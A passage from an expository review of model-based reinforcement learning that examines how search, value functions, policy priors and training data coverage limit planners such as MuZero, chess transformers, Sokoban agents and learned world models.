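|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 | 20% | −0.3 | 37% |
| B | 30% | 35 | 70% | +0.4 | 45% |
| C | 20% | 5 | 10% | −0.1 | 18% |

For B, 0.30 × e^0.4 is 0.448, and rescaling hardly changes it. The policy now gives B the highest probability without any search. The next search starts with this higher prior for B, so it can use more of its simulations to explore what happens after B.

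In a real network, the same weights produce the scores for every position, so each training step has to be much smaller. But sharing the weights also helps the policy in unsearched positions that resemble those from training.

### Switching off the search in MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested MuZero on eight tasks. Two were Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Hero. The others were Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes), Sokoban, Go on a small 9 × 9 board, and three control tasks with simulated bodies.

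MuZero searches to compute learning targets, to choose actions while it gathers training data, and to choose actions in the final test. The researchers trained versions that searched for only some of these purposes. The most limited version looked one step ahead with its model to compute learning targets and chose actions directly from its policy. Its median strength was 46.7 on a scale where an untrained agent scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100.

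The next table gives the results for three versions that used the full search during training but not in the final test:

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for data only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Go (9 × 9) | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
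| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

When training used search for both purposes, the policy alone reached a median of 90.3 percent. Searching in the final test added the remaining 9.7 points. Small differences within a row may be due to chance, since the full MuZero's score in Hero ranged from 16,105 to 37,181 across ten training runs.

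During training, search can both gather data and produce learning targets, and Sokoban and Acrobot show why these two uses can complement each other. Better data didn't help in Sokoban without better targets, and in Acrobot better targets weren't enough when the policy gathered the data alone. But when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the Acrobot model to reconstruct its observations, the version that used search only for targets began to earn rewards. So the quality of the world model affected what the policy could learn, even though the policy didn't use the model in the final test.

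Go and Acrobot were the only tasks where searching during the final test made a large difference. Without search, the agent's win rate against Pachi, a Go program of strong amateur level, fell from 72 to 40 percent, and the Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203.

The researchers did not test why, but the tasks suggest some reasons. In Go, one exact sequence of replies can decide a fight, and most games soon reach a position that never occurred in training. A policy has to judge such a position by its resemblance to others, while a search can work through the replies. Acrobot is a double pendulum with too few motors to control each joint directly, and the agent earns rewards only when the pendulum is near its upright target. A slightly inaccurate policy may let the pendulum fall and have to swing it up again. But the need for precision can't be the whole explanation. A single wrong push can make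 a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, yet the policy kept 88 percent of the full agent's strength in that game.

### Why two steps were often enough

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the search depth during training, keeping the number of simulations the same, and then tested the policy without search. On most tasks the depth made little difference. Even in Sokoban and Go, training with a search only two steps deep produced a reasonably good policy, although deeper searches produced a better one. In Minipacman, deeper searches made the policy worse.

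The likely reason is that shallow searches build on one another during training. In the example with a lobby between the corridor and the office, the delivery robot needed three moves but could look only two ahead, so it stayed in the mailroom. Suppose it sometimes starts in the lobby during training. The search finds the delivery immediately from there, and training stores a value of 10 for the lobby. The next time the robot plans from the mailroom, two moves take it to the lobby and the total is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8, so it sets off, even though it still looks only two moves ahead.

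This only works if the stored values are accurate where the search needs them. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search of trained agents with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy. Any amount of this search made performance collapse. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy without searching.

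The researchers attribute the collapse to the value function, which had learned mostly from actions the policy favours and was less reliable for other actions. *TD-M(PC)²* found a similar mismatch in TD-MPC2. The trained model stayed the same, so changing the planner was enough to cause the failure, as it was for PDDL planners given the same files.

### Longer searches in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues gave fully trained MuZero networks more time to search in Go. Play kept improving as they extended the search from the 0.1 seconds per move used in training to 10 seconds, which suggests that the policy had not already learned most of what a search can find. Even in these much longer searches, MuZero, using its learned model, matched AlphaZero, which used the real rules.

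MuZero's average score across the 57 Atari games rose only slightly with more search, up to about 100 simulations, then stayed roughly stable with a slight decline. It already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models were less accurate than the Go model, so looking further ahead added errors as well as information. Hamrick and colleagues found some support for this. With 625 simulations, their agents scored a median of 4.7 points below their usual level, possibly because errors built up over the longer predicted paths. The policy may also have left little for search to improve, since even a perfect simulator raised the median by only about 2 points.

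Training can also need surprisingly little search. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. It still learned to play effectively, though networks trained with more simulations improved faster.

### Chess without search

Chess allows a cleaner comparison, because its rules give every program an exact world model. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a single network to reproduce the results of a conventional chess search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine of the time, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these 15 billion evaluations. To play, the transformer rates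 each legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

The transformer solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.3 percent of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have memorised the solutions. It reached an Elo rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, in fast online games against humans, and 2,299 in a tournament against other programs. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, partly because of this gap between the ratings and partly because nobody has tested them in slow games.

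Ruoss and colleagues also entered two programs that normally search, AlphaZero and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero, each with search on and with search off. A player with a 400-point Elo lead has an expected score of about 91 percent, counting a draw as half a win.

| Program | Policy alone | Value function, one move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
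| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search raised Leela's rating by 566 points over the policy alone, enough for an expected score of 96 percent against it. The transformer was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. In chess, a network can learn enough from search to play very well without it, but searching at the moment of action still adds a great deal of skill.

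Newer networks have narrowed the gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on games that Leela had played against itself with search. With one network evaluation per move, its policy reached 2,374 in a similar tournament. The 270-million-parameter transformer again reached 2,299, and it needed more than 50 times as much computation per move.

Monroe and colleagues then replaced an older network in the full Leela engine with the new one, which was about the same size. The engine gained more than 100 Elo points. Both versions searched with the exact rules of chess, so the improvement must have come from the network guiding the search better, not from a better world model.

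### Lookahead inside the network

A network that plays without an external search may still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. The network stores separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for traces of a particular future move.

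They began by replacing the activations on one square with activations from a slightly altered position. The most revealing square was the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activations in a middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent. Among the other squares, leaving out the first move's destination and the square where the position had been altered, the most important one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. The network's choice of first move therefore depended on information about a later move.

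Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries this information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Removing this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while removing the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network had a much smaller effect. A probe (a small model trained to read the network's activations) identified the player's next move with 92 percent accuracy. This accuracy shows only that the information is present, so the evidence that the network uses it comes from the two interventions.

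Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It considers several possible lines, but its look-ahead varies a lot with the position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a Leela network's computation into simpler parts and found that the network reasons about different moves in parallel.

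Leela's network was trained to predict only the search's visit counts for the current move and the result of the game, not the lines that the search had examined. It developed lookahead because this helped it predict those targets.

Sokoban is a stronger test, because researchers have found planning in a network that never learned from a search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studies a recurrent network that processes each observation three times before acting and was trained by model-free reinforcement learning on puzzles with four boxes. Using probes on the network's activations, researchers could read, square by square, where the agent would walk and in which direction it would push each box.

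To test whether these plans affect the agent's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. They altered the network's activations to represent "never" along the short route and the direction to move at the start of the longer one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the longer route in 98.8 percent of cases, compared with 27.8 percent for random changes of similar size. When the aim was to make a box take the longer route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, as one would expect if it used the extra time to search.

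*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of the network's weights encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. These weights extend possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a path meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another path can replace it.

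The Sokoban agent complicates the claim about world models. It seems to have both a world model and a search procedure, but they are parts of the same trained weights, so nobody can keep the search and insert a model of a different domain, as one can with a PDDL planner.

### When the network looks ahead and still gets it wrong

Internal lookahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded a move from each layer of Leela's network. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles where an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' interventions gave similar results on these puzzles, so the lookahead was still working.

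The final choice was often a quiet move instead of a sacrifice or a check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play, so they altered the activations to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions, which suggests that a bias toward safe play explains many of the errors. On a general set of puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

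An external search could also correct the policy's mistakes. When the researchers ran the search from Leela's training on these puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1 percent of the visits. They think the network probably never saw such positions in training, where it would have learned the right move from them. The policy had learned a preference that works well in ordinary games but fails in these positions, and searching at the moment of action made up for that failure.

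### Did training still need the search?

On six of Hamrick and colleagues' eight tasks, the policy kept at least 87 percent of the full agent's performance when it acted without search. So we can't credit most of MuZero's success on those tasks to a generic search over a world model just before each action. The agent runs the same search code in Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, but it has a different policy for each game, and that policy already contains most of what the agent needs to choose an action.

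A defender of the model claim can reply that the policy became good only because a search used a model during training. Hamrick and colleagues' results support this. Among their versions tested without search, median strength was 90.3 percent after training with the full search and 46.7 percent after training with one step of lookahead.

Schrittwieser and colleagues made a similar comparison in Ms. Pac-Man. They replaced MuZero's search-based training with Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the value of each action from experience, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The Q-learning agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

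The chess networks also depended on search, since their training data came from Stockfish's or Leela's searches. Monroe and colleagues found that the type of network used in the search that generated the games hardly mattered, and concluded that the teacher's strength was far more important. Miłosz and colleagues then tried to improve a network of this kind through self-play without search. After about 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, but its playing strength hardly changed. Most of the improvement came in puzzles where the original network had already ranked the right move second or third. In this short run, training without search added little to what the network had learned from search.

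The reply doesn't hold in every domain. The Sokoban agent learned to plan without external search or a separate model, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that agents of its type outperform MuZero in that game. Hamrick and colleagues point out that model-free methods could carry out the one-step version of MuZero's training, so strong final performance may not require a separate model in some domains.

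Even where the reply is right, the world model helps train the policy but doesn't limit what the policy can do afterwards. If someone deleted MuZero's dynamics function after training, the agent could no longer predict the result of any action, but the policy could still act because it needs only the current hidden state. Based on Hamrick and colleagues' results, it would keep about 92 percent of the full agent's strength in Ms. Pac-Man, but only a third in Acrobot.

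## Does a better model let the same search reach further?

The most direct way to test whether a world model sets a planner's reach is to keep the search fixed and replace only the model. If the model sets the reach, a perfect model should let the same search find plans it missed before.

A comparison in Go comes close to testing whether a better model lets the same search reach further. MuZero, which learned its model, matched AlphaZero, which was given the real rules, even when Schrittwieser and colleagues let both search up to a hundred times as long as in training. But the two programs also had different policy and value networks, so MuZero's networks could have made up for a weaker model by guiding the search better.

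### Giving a trained agent the real simulator

Hamrick and colleagues took trained MuZero agents for all their tasks except Go, kept the policy prior and value function, and replaced the learned dynamics in the tree search with the environment's own simulator. With 25, 125 or 625 simulations per action, this raised scores by a median of only about 2 percentage points above the agents' normal level.

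Ms. Pac-Man was the main exception, and its score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Part of this gain came from extra information. The agent receives only the last four screen images, which don't show when the ghosts will stop being edible. The simulator tracks this, so the search can plan around it. Hamrick and colleagues warn that a realistic model might therefore achieve less.

In Minipacman, longer searches lowered the score with the learned model but raised it with the simulator, so errors in the model must have caused the decline. In other tasks there was little left to gain, as with the Sokoban agent, which already solved 96 percent of its puzzles. The small median gain therefore shows that model errors did little to limit these agents in situations like those they had trained on, not that accurate models are useless.

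Unfamiliar situations leave more room for improvement. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, either from the same random generator or designed by hand. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then scores dropped sharply. With the simulator, search helped more, especially when the agent had trained on few mazes, and scores began to fall only at 3,125 simulations.

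A better model did extend the planner's reach, but the scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes. The remaining gap can be explained by the policy prior and value function, which had learned from only a few mazes, but not by the simulator, which is equally accurate in new and old mazes.

### How a value function can spoil a perfect model

Breadth-first search made Hamrick and colleagues' agents collapse even when it used the simulator. The simulator predicted every state correctly, and this search ignores the policy prior, so the value function was the only learned part that could introduce errors into the search.

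Suppose a Sokoban agent has five possible actions. The best is worth 0.9 and the other four are worth 0.6 each. The agent has often taken the best action in similar positions, so its estimate for that action is accurate. It has rarely taken the others, so each of those estimates is off by 0.4, with equal chances of being too high or too low. An overestimated action therefore seems worth 1.0. A search that tries all five actions and picks the one with the highest estimate will choose wrongly if it overestimates any of the four. The probability of this is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94 percent.

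MuZero's usual search is much less exposed to this problem. If the policy gives each of the four poor actions a prior of 1 percent, after 25 simulations the bonus for an untried action is only 0.01 × √25 × 1.25, or about 0.06. That is far below 0.9, so the search never evaluates the action and its inflated value has no effect.

MuZero also averages the values it finds, while Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search keeps the highest. If a position is worth 0.5 and four predictions for it are 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, their average is 0.525 but their maximum is 0.8.

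### Which errors matter to a planner?

A model can be better in ways that don't help a planner. *World-in-World* (2025) tested various world models with one planning strategy in four interactive environments. Better-looking generated images did not reliably lead to more completed tasks. Controllability, or how well the predictions follow the chosen actions, mattered more. Further training on records of actions and observations also helped more than switching to a better video generator.

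Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define precisely which errors a planner can ignore. They start from the Bellman operator, which computes one step of lookahead for a policy π:

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, r is the expected reward, p is the probability of each next state, and v is any function that gives a number to every state. A learned model has its own rewards and probabilities, and so its own operator T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

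T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Suppose the delivery robot's corridor has a lamp that is on half the time, and the model predicts that it is always off. Moving from the mailroom to the corridor costs 1, and the corridor is worth 10 whether the lamp is on or off. With γ = 1, the true result of one step is −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and the model's result is −1 + 10 = 9. The model is wrong about the lamp half the time, but it is value equivalent for this policy and this value function.

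If V also included a function that is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, the true result would be −0.5 and the model's result −1, so the model would no longer qualify. As V and Π grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect one is left.

Leaving a policy out of Π can do much more harm than ignoring a lamp. Suppose the mailroom has a hatch through which the robot can deliver the parcel at once, for a reward of 10. The robot has never used it, and the model predicts that the hatch does nothing. The model correctly values the corridor route at 9, but it values the hatch at 0. The planner therefore sends the robot down the corridor, and more search in the same model would never reveal the better option.

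Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Proper Value Equivalence*. If a model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality, whatever else the model ignores. If there is only one optimal policy and the requirement leaves out just that one, planning can fail.

They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on its errors in these values. But in practice MuZero trains on actions it has taken, which are a small part of what its policies could do. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, also find that losses of this kind, as normally used, do not always lead to the correct model and value function.

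The missing tiebreak rule in Aguilar Martín's war game resembles the hatch, since random play rarely triggered the rule but competent play often did. The experiment is also unusually clean evidence that the model affects how well a search plays, because the search judged positions by random play and had no trained policy or value function that could have changed along with the model. The 9-percentage-point drop in win rate therefore came from the model.

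Aguilar Martín built another game, Beacon, in which the model must also work out hidden information from a player's observations. A faulty version of the part of the model that does this made no mistakes in 8,156 checks on random games, but the planner using it lost every game. A planner with a correct version scored 50 percent.

### Where MuZero's model stops working

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far MuZero's model is from being value equivalent. They used three tasks with predictable results: Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land, and the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they defined the model's error as

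|Σ γᵏ(real rewardₖ − predicted rewardₖ)|, summing over k = 0, …, h − 1

Over short sequences the error was close to zero. Over longer ones it grew, even for the policy that had collected the training data.

The researchers then tested every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the policies that the same agent learned later. A planner is unlikely to discover a better policy if its model gives that policy the wrong value. The misjudgment of later policies was less clear in Breakout, possibly because the comparison covered only five steps.

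To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran the same tree search with the learned model and with the true one. They tried each model with MuZero's policy prior and with a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value function with random play inside the model, so that only the model and the prior differed between the versions. The learned model gave these results:

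| Task | With the uniform prior | With the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some extent, but far less well than the true model | Better than the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but never beat the policy alone |

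In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, searching with the true model improved on the policy much more than searching with the learned model did. With the true model, the policy prior also made less difference, and its advantage shrank faster as the number of simulations grew.

A prior normally saves time by determining which actions a search tries first. With a learned model, it also helps protect the search from model errors, because it favours actions that the agent has often taken, for which the model is more accurate. He et al. confirmed this in Cart Pole early in training, where the paths that the search explored had smaller prediction errors with the policy prior than with a uniform one.

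These results make the model look more important than Hamrick and colleagues' results do, which may be partly due to the experiment's design. Without a value function, the search relied on predictions of up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, although the model was trained to predict only 10 and 5 steps ahead. MuZero normally avoids such long predictions by using the value function as soon as it adds a state to the tree, so the complete failures are partly due to using the model for a task it wasn't trained to do.

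### Turning hidden states back into pictures

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, looked at the predictions more directly by training MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states into images. They did this for 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong.

In the two board games, the predicted positions were clear for the first few moves but blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or disappeared much sooner. The ball in Breakout was missing even from the decoded image of the current screen. The hidden state may still have contained information about the ball, since a decoder can fail to reproduce an object that covers only a few pixels.

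The search also explored positions that can't occur. In Gomoku it placed stones on occupied points and kept playing after someone had won. Playing past the end of the game did little damage, because the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten more moves.

Averaging helped limit the effect of other errors in Go. The average of 15 or 30 predicted values was much more accurate than a single prediction many moves ahead, probably because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made no real difference, but the errors stopped growing after a while.

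When Guei and colleagues increased the number of simulations, play improved in Go and Gomoku. It stayed the same in Pong, where the agent already scored almost perfectly, and got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man once searches reached thousands of simulations. This fits Schrittwieser and colleagues' suggestion that MuZero's Atari models are less accurate than its Go model. A flawed model can work well for a short search and still limit what a longer one achieves.

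### Counting the branches

A perfect model would remove these errors, but the planner would still have to find a good plan among all the possible ones. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with a chain of states that has a reward at the end. In every state, one of A actions moves the agent forward, and all the others lead to a dead end where it can never earn anything. A planner with a perfect model tries m random sequences of n actions each. A sequence stays on the chain with probability 1/Aⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

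1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions to choose from at each step and 1,000 sequences, the chance is 63 percent for sequences of three actions and one in ten million for sequences of ten. A perfect value function at the end of each sequence doesn't help, because nearly all the sequences have already reached the dead end.

Better guidance can solve the problem without any change to the model. If the planner draws its actions from a policy that picks the right one half the time, a sequence of ten succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁰, and 1,000 sequences give a 62 percent chance of at least one success. A perfect value function is even more effective if the planner uses it after every step, because the planner then needs to try each of the ten available actions only once per step to find the one that leads to a state with nonzero value.

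Go has far more branches than this chain. An empty board allows about 17 billion sequences of four moves, and examining each once at MuZero's speed of 800 simulations in 0.1 seconds would take about 25 days. AlphaZero has the exact rules, but it can use them effectively only because its policy and value networks narrow the search to a few sequences.

Researchers have seen the same need for guidance with models written as code. Lehrach and colleagues found that value functions written by a language model significantly improved their searches. They had no correct values to test these functions against, so they generated several, ran a tournament between them and kept the winner. In classical planning, too, planners with better heuristics solved many more tasks from unchanged domain files.

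### When search makes a good agent worse

Chang and colleagues also compared two learned agents with similar world models. One was TD-MPC2. The other, MR.Q, trains a world model only to learn useful features and normally acts without search. The researchers gave MR.Q the same planner as TD-MPC2 and measured how much search changed each agent's score. They also measured how far the predicted value of a plan was from its true value. These are three of their simulated control tasks, in which scores can reach 1,000:

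| Task | Prediction error, MR.Q | Prediction error, TD-MPC2 | Effect of search, MR.Q | Effect of search, TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 3.1 | 33.9 | −28 | +236 |
| Walker, running | 12.5 | 12.2 | −263 | +158 |
| Humanoid, standing | 4.0 | 41.2 | −757 | +234 |

Search hurt MR.Q's performance in all three tasks, even though MR.Q's predictions were about as accurate as TD-MPC2's in one task and much more accurate in the other two. Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to the value function, which overestimates rarely tried actions for the same reason *TD-M(PC)²* identified in TD-MPC2.

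Their remedy is to train ten value functions and use the lowest estimate. Suppose the ten estimates for a rarely tried action range from 3 to 12. The planner values the action at 3, so one inflated estimate is unlikely to make the planner choose it. For a familiar action, the ten estimates nearly agree, so the lowest is close to the rest.

With this and a few smaller changes, the new agent, MRS.Q, outperformed MR.Q and TD-MPC2 on three of four groups of tasks. On one of these groups its normalised score was 1.54, and reducing the ten value functions to two lowered the score by 0.63. The planner and the design of the world model stayed the same, but changing the value function also changes the data an agent collects.

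Perfect models have also brought only small gains in background planning. In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) studied agents that use several predicted steps to train their value functions. When they replaced the learned dynamics with perfect dynamics, without changing the number of predicted steps, the agents needed only slightly less real experience. Predicting more steps helped at first, but each additional step helped less.

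### What limited reach in each experiment

The experiments don't all point to the same part of the planner:

| Experiment | Main limit on reach |
|---|---|
| Go with long searches | Not the model, since MuZero matched AlphaZero |
| Simulator in familiar tasks | Mostly not the model, except in Ms. Pac-Man, where the simulator also revealed hidden information |
| Simulator in new mazes | The model at first, then the value function and policy prior |
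| Breadth-first search with the simulator | The value function |
| Cart Pole and Lunar Lander without a value function | The model, although the policy prior reduced the effect of its errors |
| Breakout without a value function | Probably the model, which had to predict much further ahead than in training |
| War game with a missing rule | The model |
| Random search along a chain | The lack of a policy prior, or of a value function applied at every step |
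| MR.Q with TD-MPC2's planner | The value function |

The claim that world models set a planner's reach has its strongest support in the war game and in He and colleagues' tests, where the search had no value function and depended on the model to evaluate every plan. In Hamrick and colleagues' tests, the same search with a perfect model still fell short in new mazes because the parts that guided the search had not learned to handle those mazes.

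## Does the training data decide where the model works?

When Hamrick and colleagues tested planning in new mazes, even a perfect simulator could not make up for a policy and value function trained on only a few mazes. A learned world model depends on its training experience in the same way. This suggests another explanation for a planner's reach, which is that the learning procedure is general and the training data determine where the resulting model works.

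### The argument from the learning procedure

A learning procedure takes data and random starting weights and returns trained weights. DreamerV3 uses nearly the same procedure for Pong and Minecraft, so the differences between the trained agents must come from the data or from chance. Chance seems to matter little when the method of collecting data is fixed. Zanatta and colleagues retrained their drone world models with five random seeds, and the loss varied by less than 5 percent.

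If the training data decides where the model works, the claim that world models set a planner's reach is incomplete. The model may explain why a planner is competent at Go and not at chess, but the model was learned from Go games. This view can be tested, since it implies that training on broader data should extend the planner's reach without any change to the code.

How broad the data must be depends on the plan. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proves a bound on how far a model can misjudge a policy's value. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most

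δ(c) + √(0.35 c η)

Here η measures the model's prediction error on its training distribution, and c is any number from 1 upwards. δ(c) is the chance that the policy reaches a situation and action that it visits more than c times as often as they appear in the data. Suppose η is 0.001 and δ(10) is 0.05. The bound for c = 10 is then 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. If the plan relies on a delivery hatch that no robot has used, δ is 1 for every c, so the bound gives no guarantee.

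### Where predictions fail

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested the link between data coverage and prediction. They collected 65,600 trajectories, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks that include robot arms, walking robots, mazes and Atari games. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held out the other 10. Like DreamerV3's world model, it has an encoder and a decoder for images and a dynamics network for predictions.

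Hansen and Wang describe three kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example or test |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | The encoder and decoder distort the current image, before any prediction | An unfamiliar maze comes out with the walls of a maze from training |
| Action-marginalized | The prediction hardly depends on the action | Swapping actions between examples barely changes the error |
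| Scene-diverging | A longer prediction becomes physically impossible | In Pong, the ball jumps back into play after a point |

One study mapped four tasks and found that errors concentrated in places the training data rarely covered. It also introduced three warning signals, one of which measures how much the prediction varies when the model starts from different random noise. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a correlation of about −0.8 with prediction quality.

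These signals measure the model's instability rather than coverage itself. Distance from the nearest training examples, a more direct measure of coverage, detected ignored actions with a score of 0.81 and diverging scenes with 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of training frames for each task did little better than chance, at 0.60 and 0.53. This makes sense because an Atari game has many more situations to cover than a pendulum, so a number of frames that is plenty for the pendulum can be too few for the game. The amount of movement in a scene predicted divergence about as well as the warning signals did, so the correlations alone can't establish that poor coverage was the cause.

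Changing the data is a better test. Each training task had 260 episodes, but episode length ranged from 25 to 1,000 steps across tasks, so drawing frames at random samples the longest tasks 40 times as often as the shortest. Hansen and Wang continued training while sampling every task equally often. Prediction quality rose by 0.88 decibels over the base model, equivalent to about 18 percent less squared error.

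Some of this gain may have come from the extra training. In another version, only the encoder and decoder trained on the rebalanced data, while the dynamics network trained for the same number of extra steps on the old mix. That version gained 0.42 decibels, and its sensitivity to actions hardly changed. Rebalancing the dynamics network's data therefore accounts for about half of the improvement and nearly all of the increased sensitivity to actions.

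In a more tightly controlled comparison, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained the same dynamics model on two datasets. Both contained the same 200 expert demonstrations, plus 1,000 episodes collected by a robot policy. One dataset used episodes from an early, more varied version of the policy, and the other used episodes from the final version. The model trained on the more varied data had lower prediction errors on both tasks, at every distance into the future.

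### Fifty trajectories from a new task

Before any further training, Hansen and Wang's model made very poor predictions for the ten held-out tasks, much worse than simply repeating the last image. They then collected 50 trajectories per task in several ways. The "curiosity" method used the model to look for trajectories with a strong warning signal and carried those out. The next table gives the prediction quality compared with repeating the last image, and the score of a planner that used the model:

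| New data | Prediction gain (decibels) | Planning score, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No actions at all | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

The planner scored about 90 percent as high with the curiosity data as with expert or human data. The model adapted to new environments without changes to its architecture, as expected from the argument about the learning procedure.

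The planning scores fit the argument less well. Data from random actions improved the predictions by 15 decibels but lowered the planning score. On ten tasks from the original training set, the model's predictions were already good, at +4.2 decibels, yet the planner scored only 0.256. The tasks differ, and each score comes from only three episodes per task. Still, if prediction quality decided the planning score, we would expect the planner to score clearly higher on the familiar tasks.

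A likely reason is that the planner starts with actions from a policy that imitates the training data and tries fewer than 100 variations, each 32 steps long, so it can't move far from what that policy suggests. Before the further training, the planner's success probably came mostly from this policy. If Hansen and Wang also retrained the policy on episodes with random actions or no actions, it would have learned to suggest useless actions. The training data's coverage therefore explains this model's predictions better than it explains the planner's success.

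### One drone, four training environments

Zanatta and colleagues tested the prediction about broader data by training the same drone in four simulated environments, each with five obstacles. In the first, the obstacles never moved. The second switched between five layouts. The third spread the obstacle positions evenly over the space from one episode to the next, and the fourth placed every obstacle independently at random. Each policy trained for 1 million interactions and then flew 200 times in every environment, and 200 times among ten random obstacles. The table gives the percentage of flights that reached the goal:

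| Training environment | One layout | Five layouts | Evenly spread | Random | Ten obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 99.5 | 89.5 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 54.5 |
| Five layouts | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 55.5 |
| Evenly spread | 97.0 | 96.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.0 |
| Random | 91.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 |

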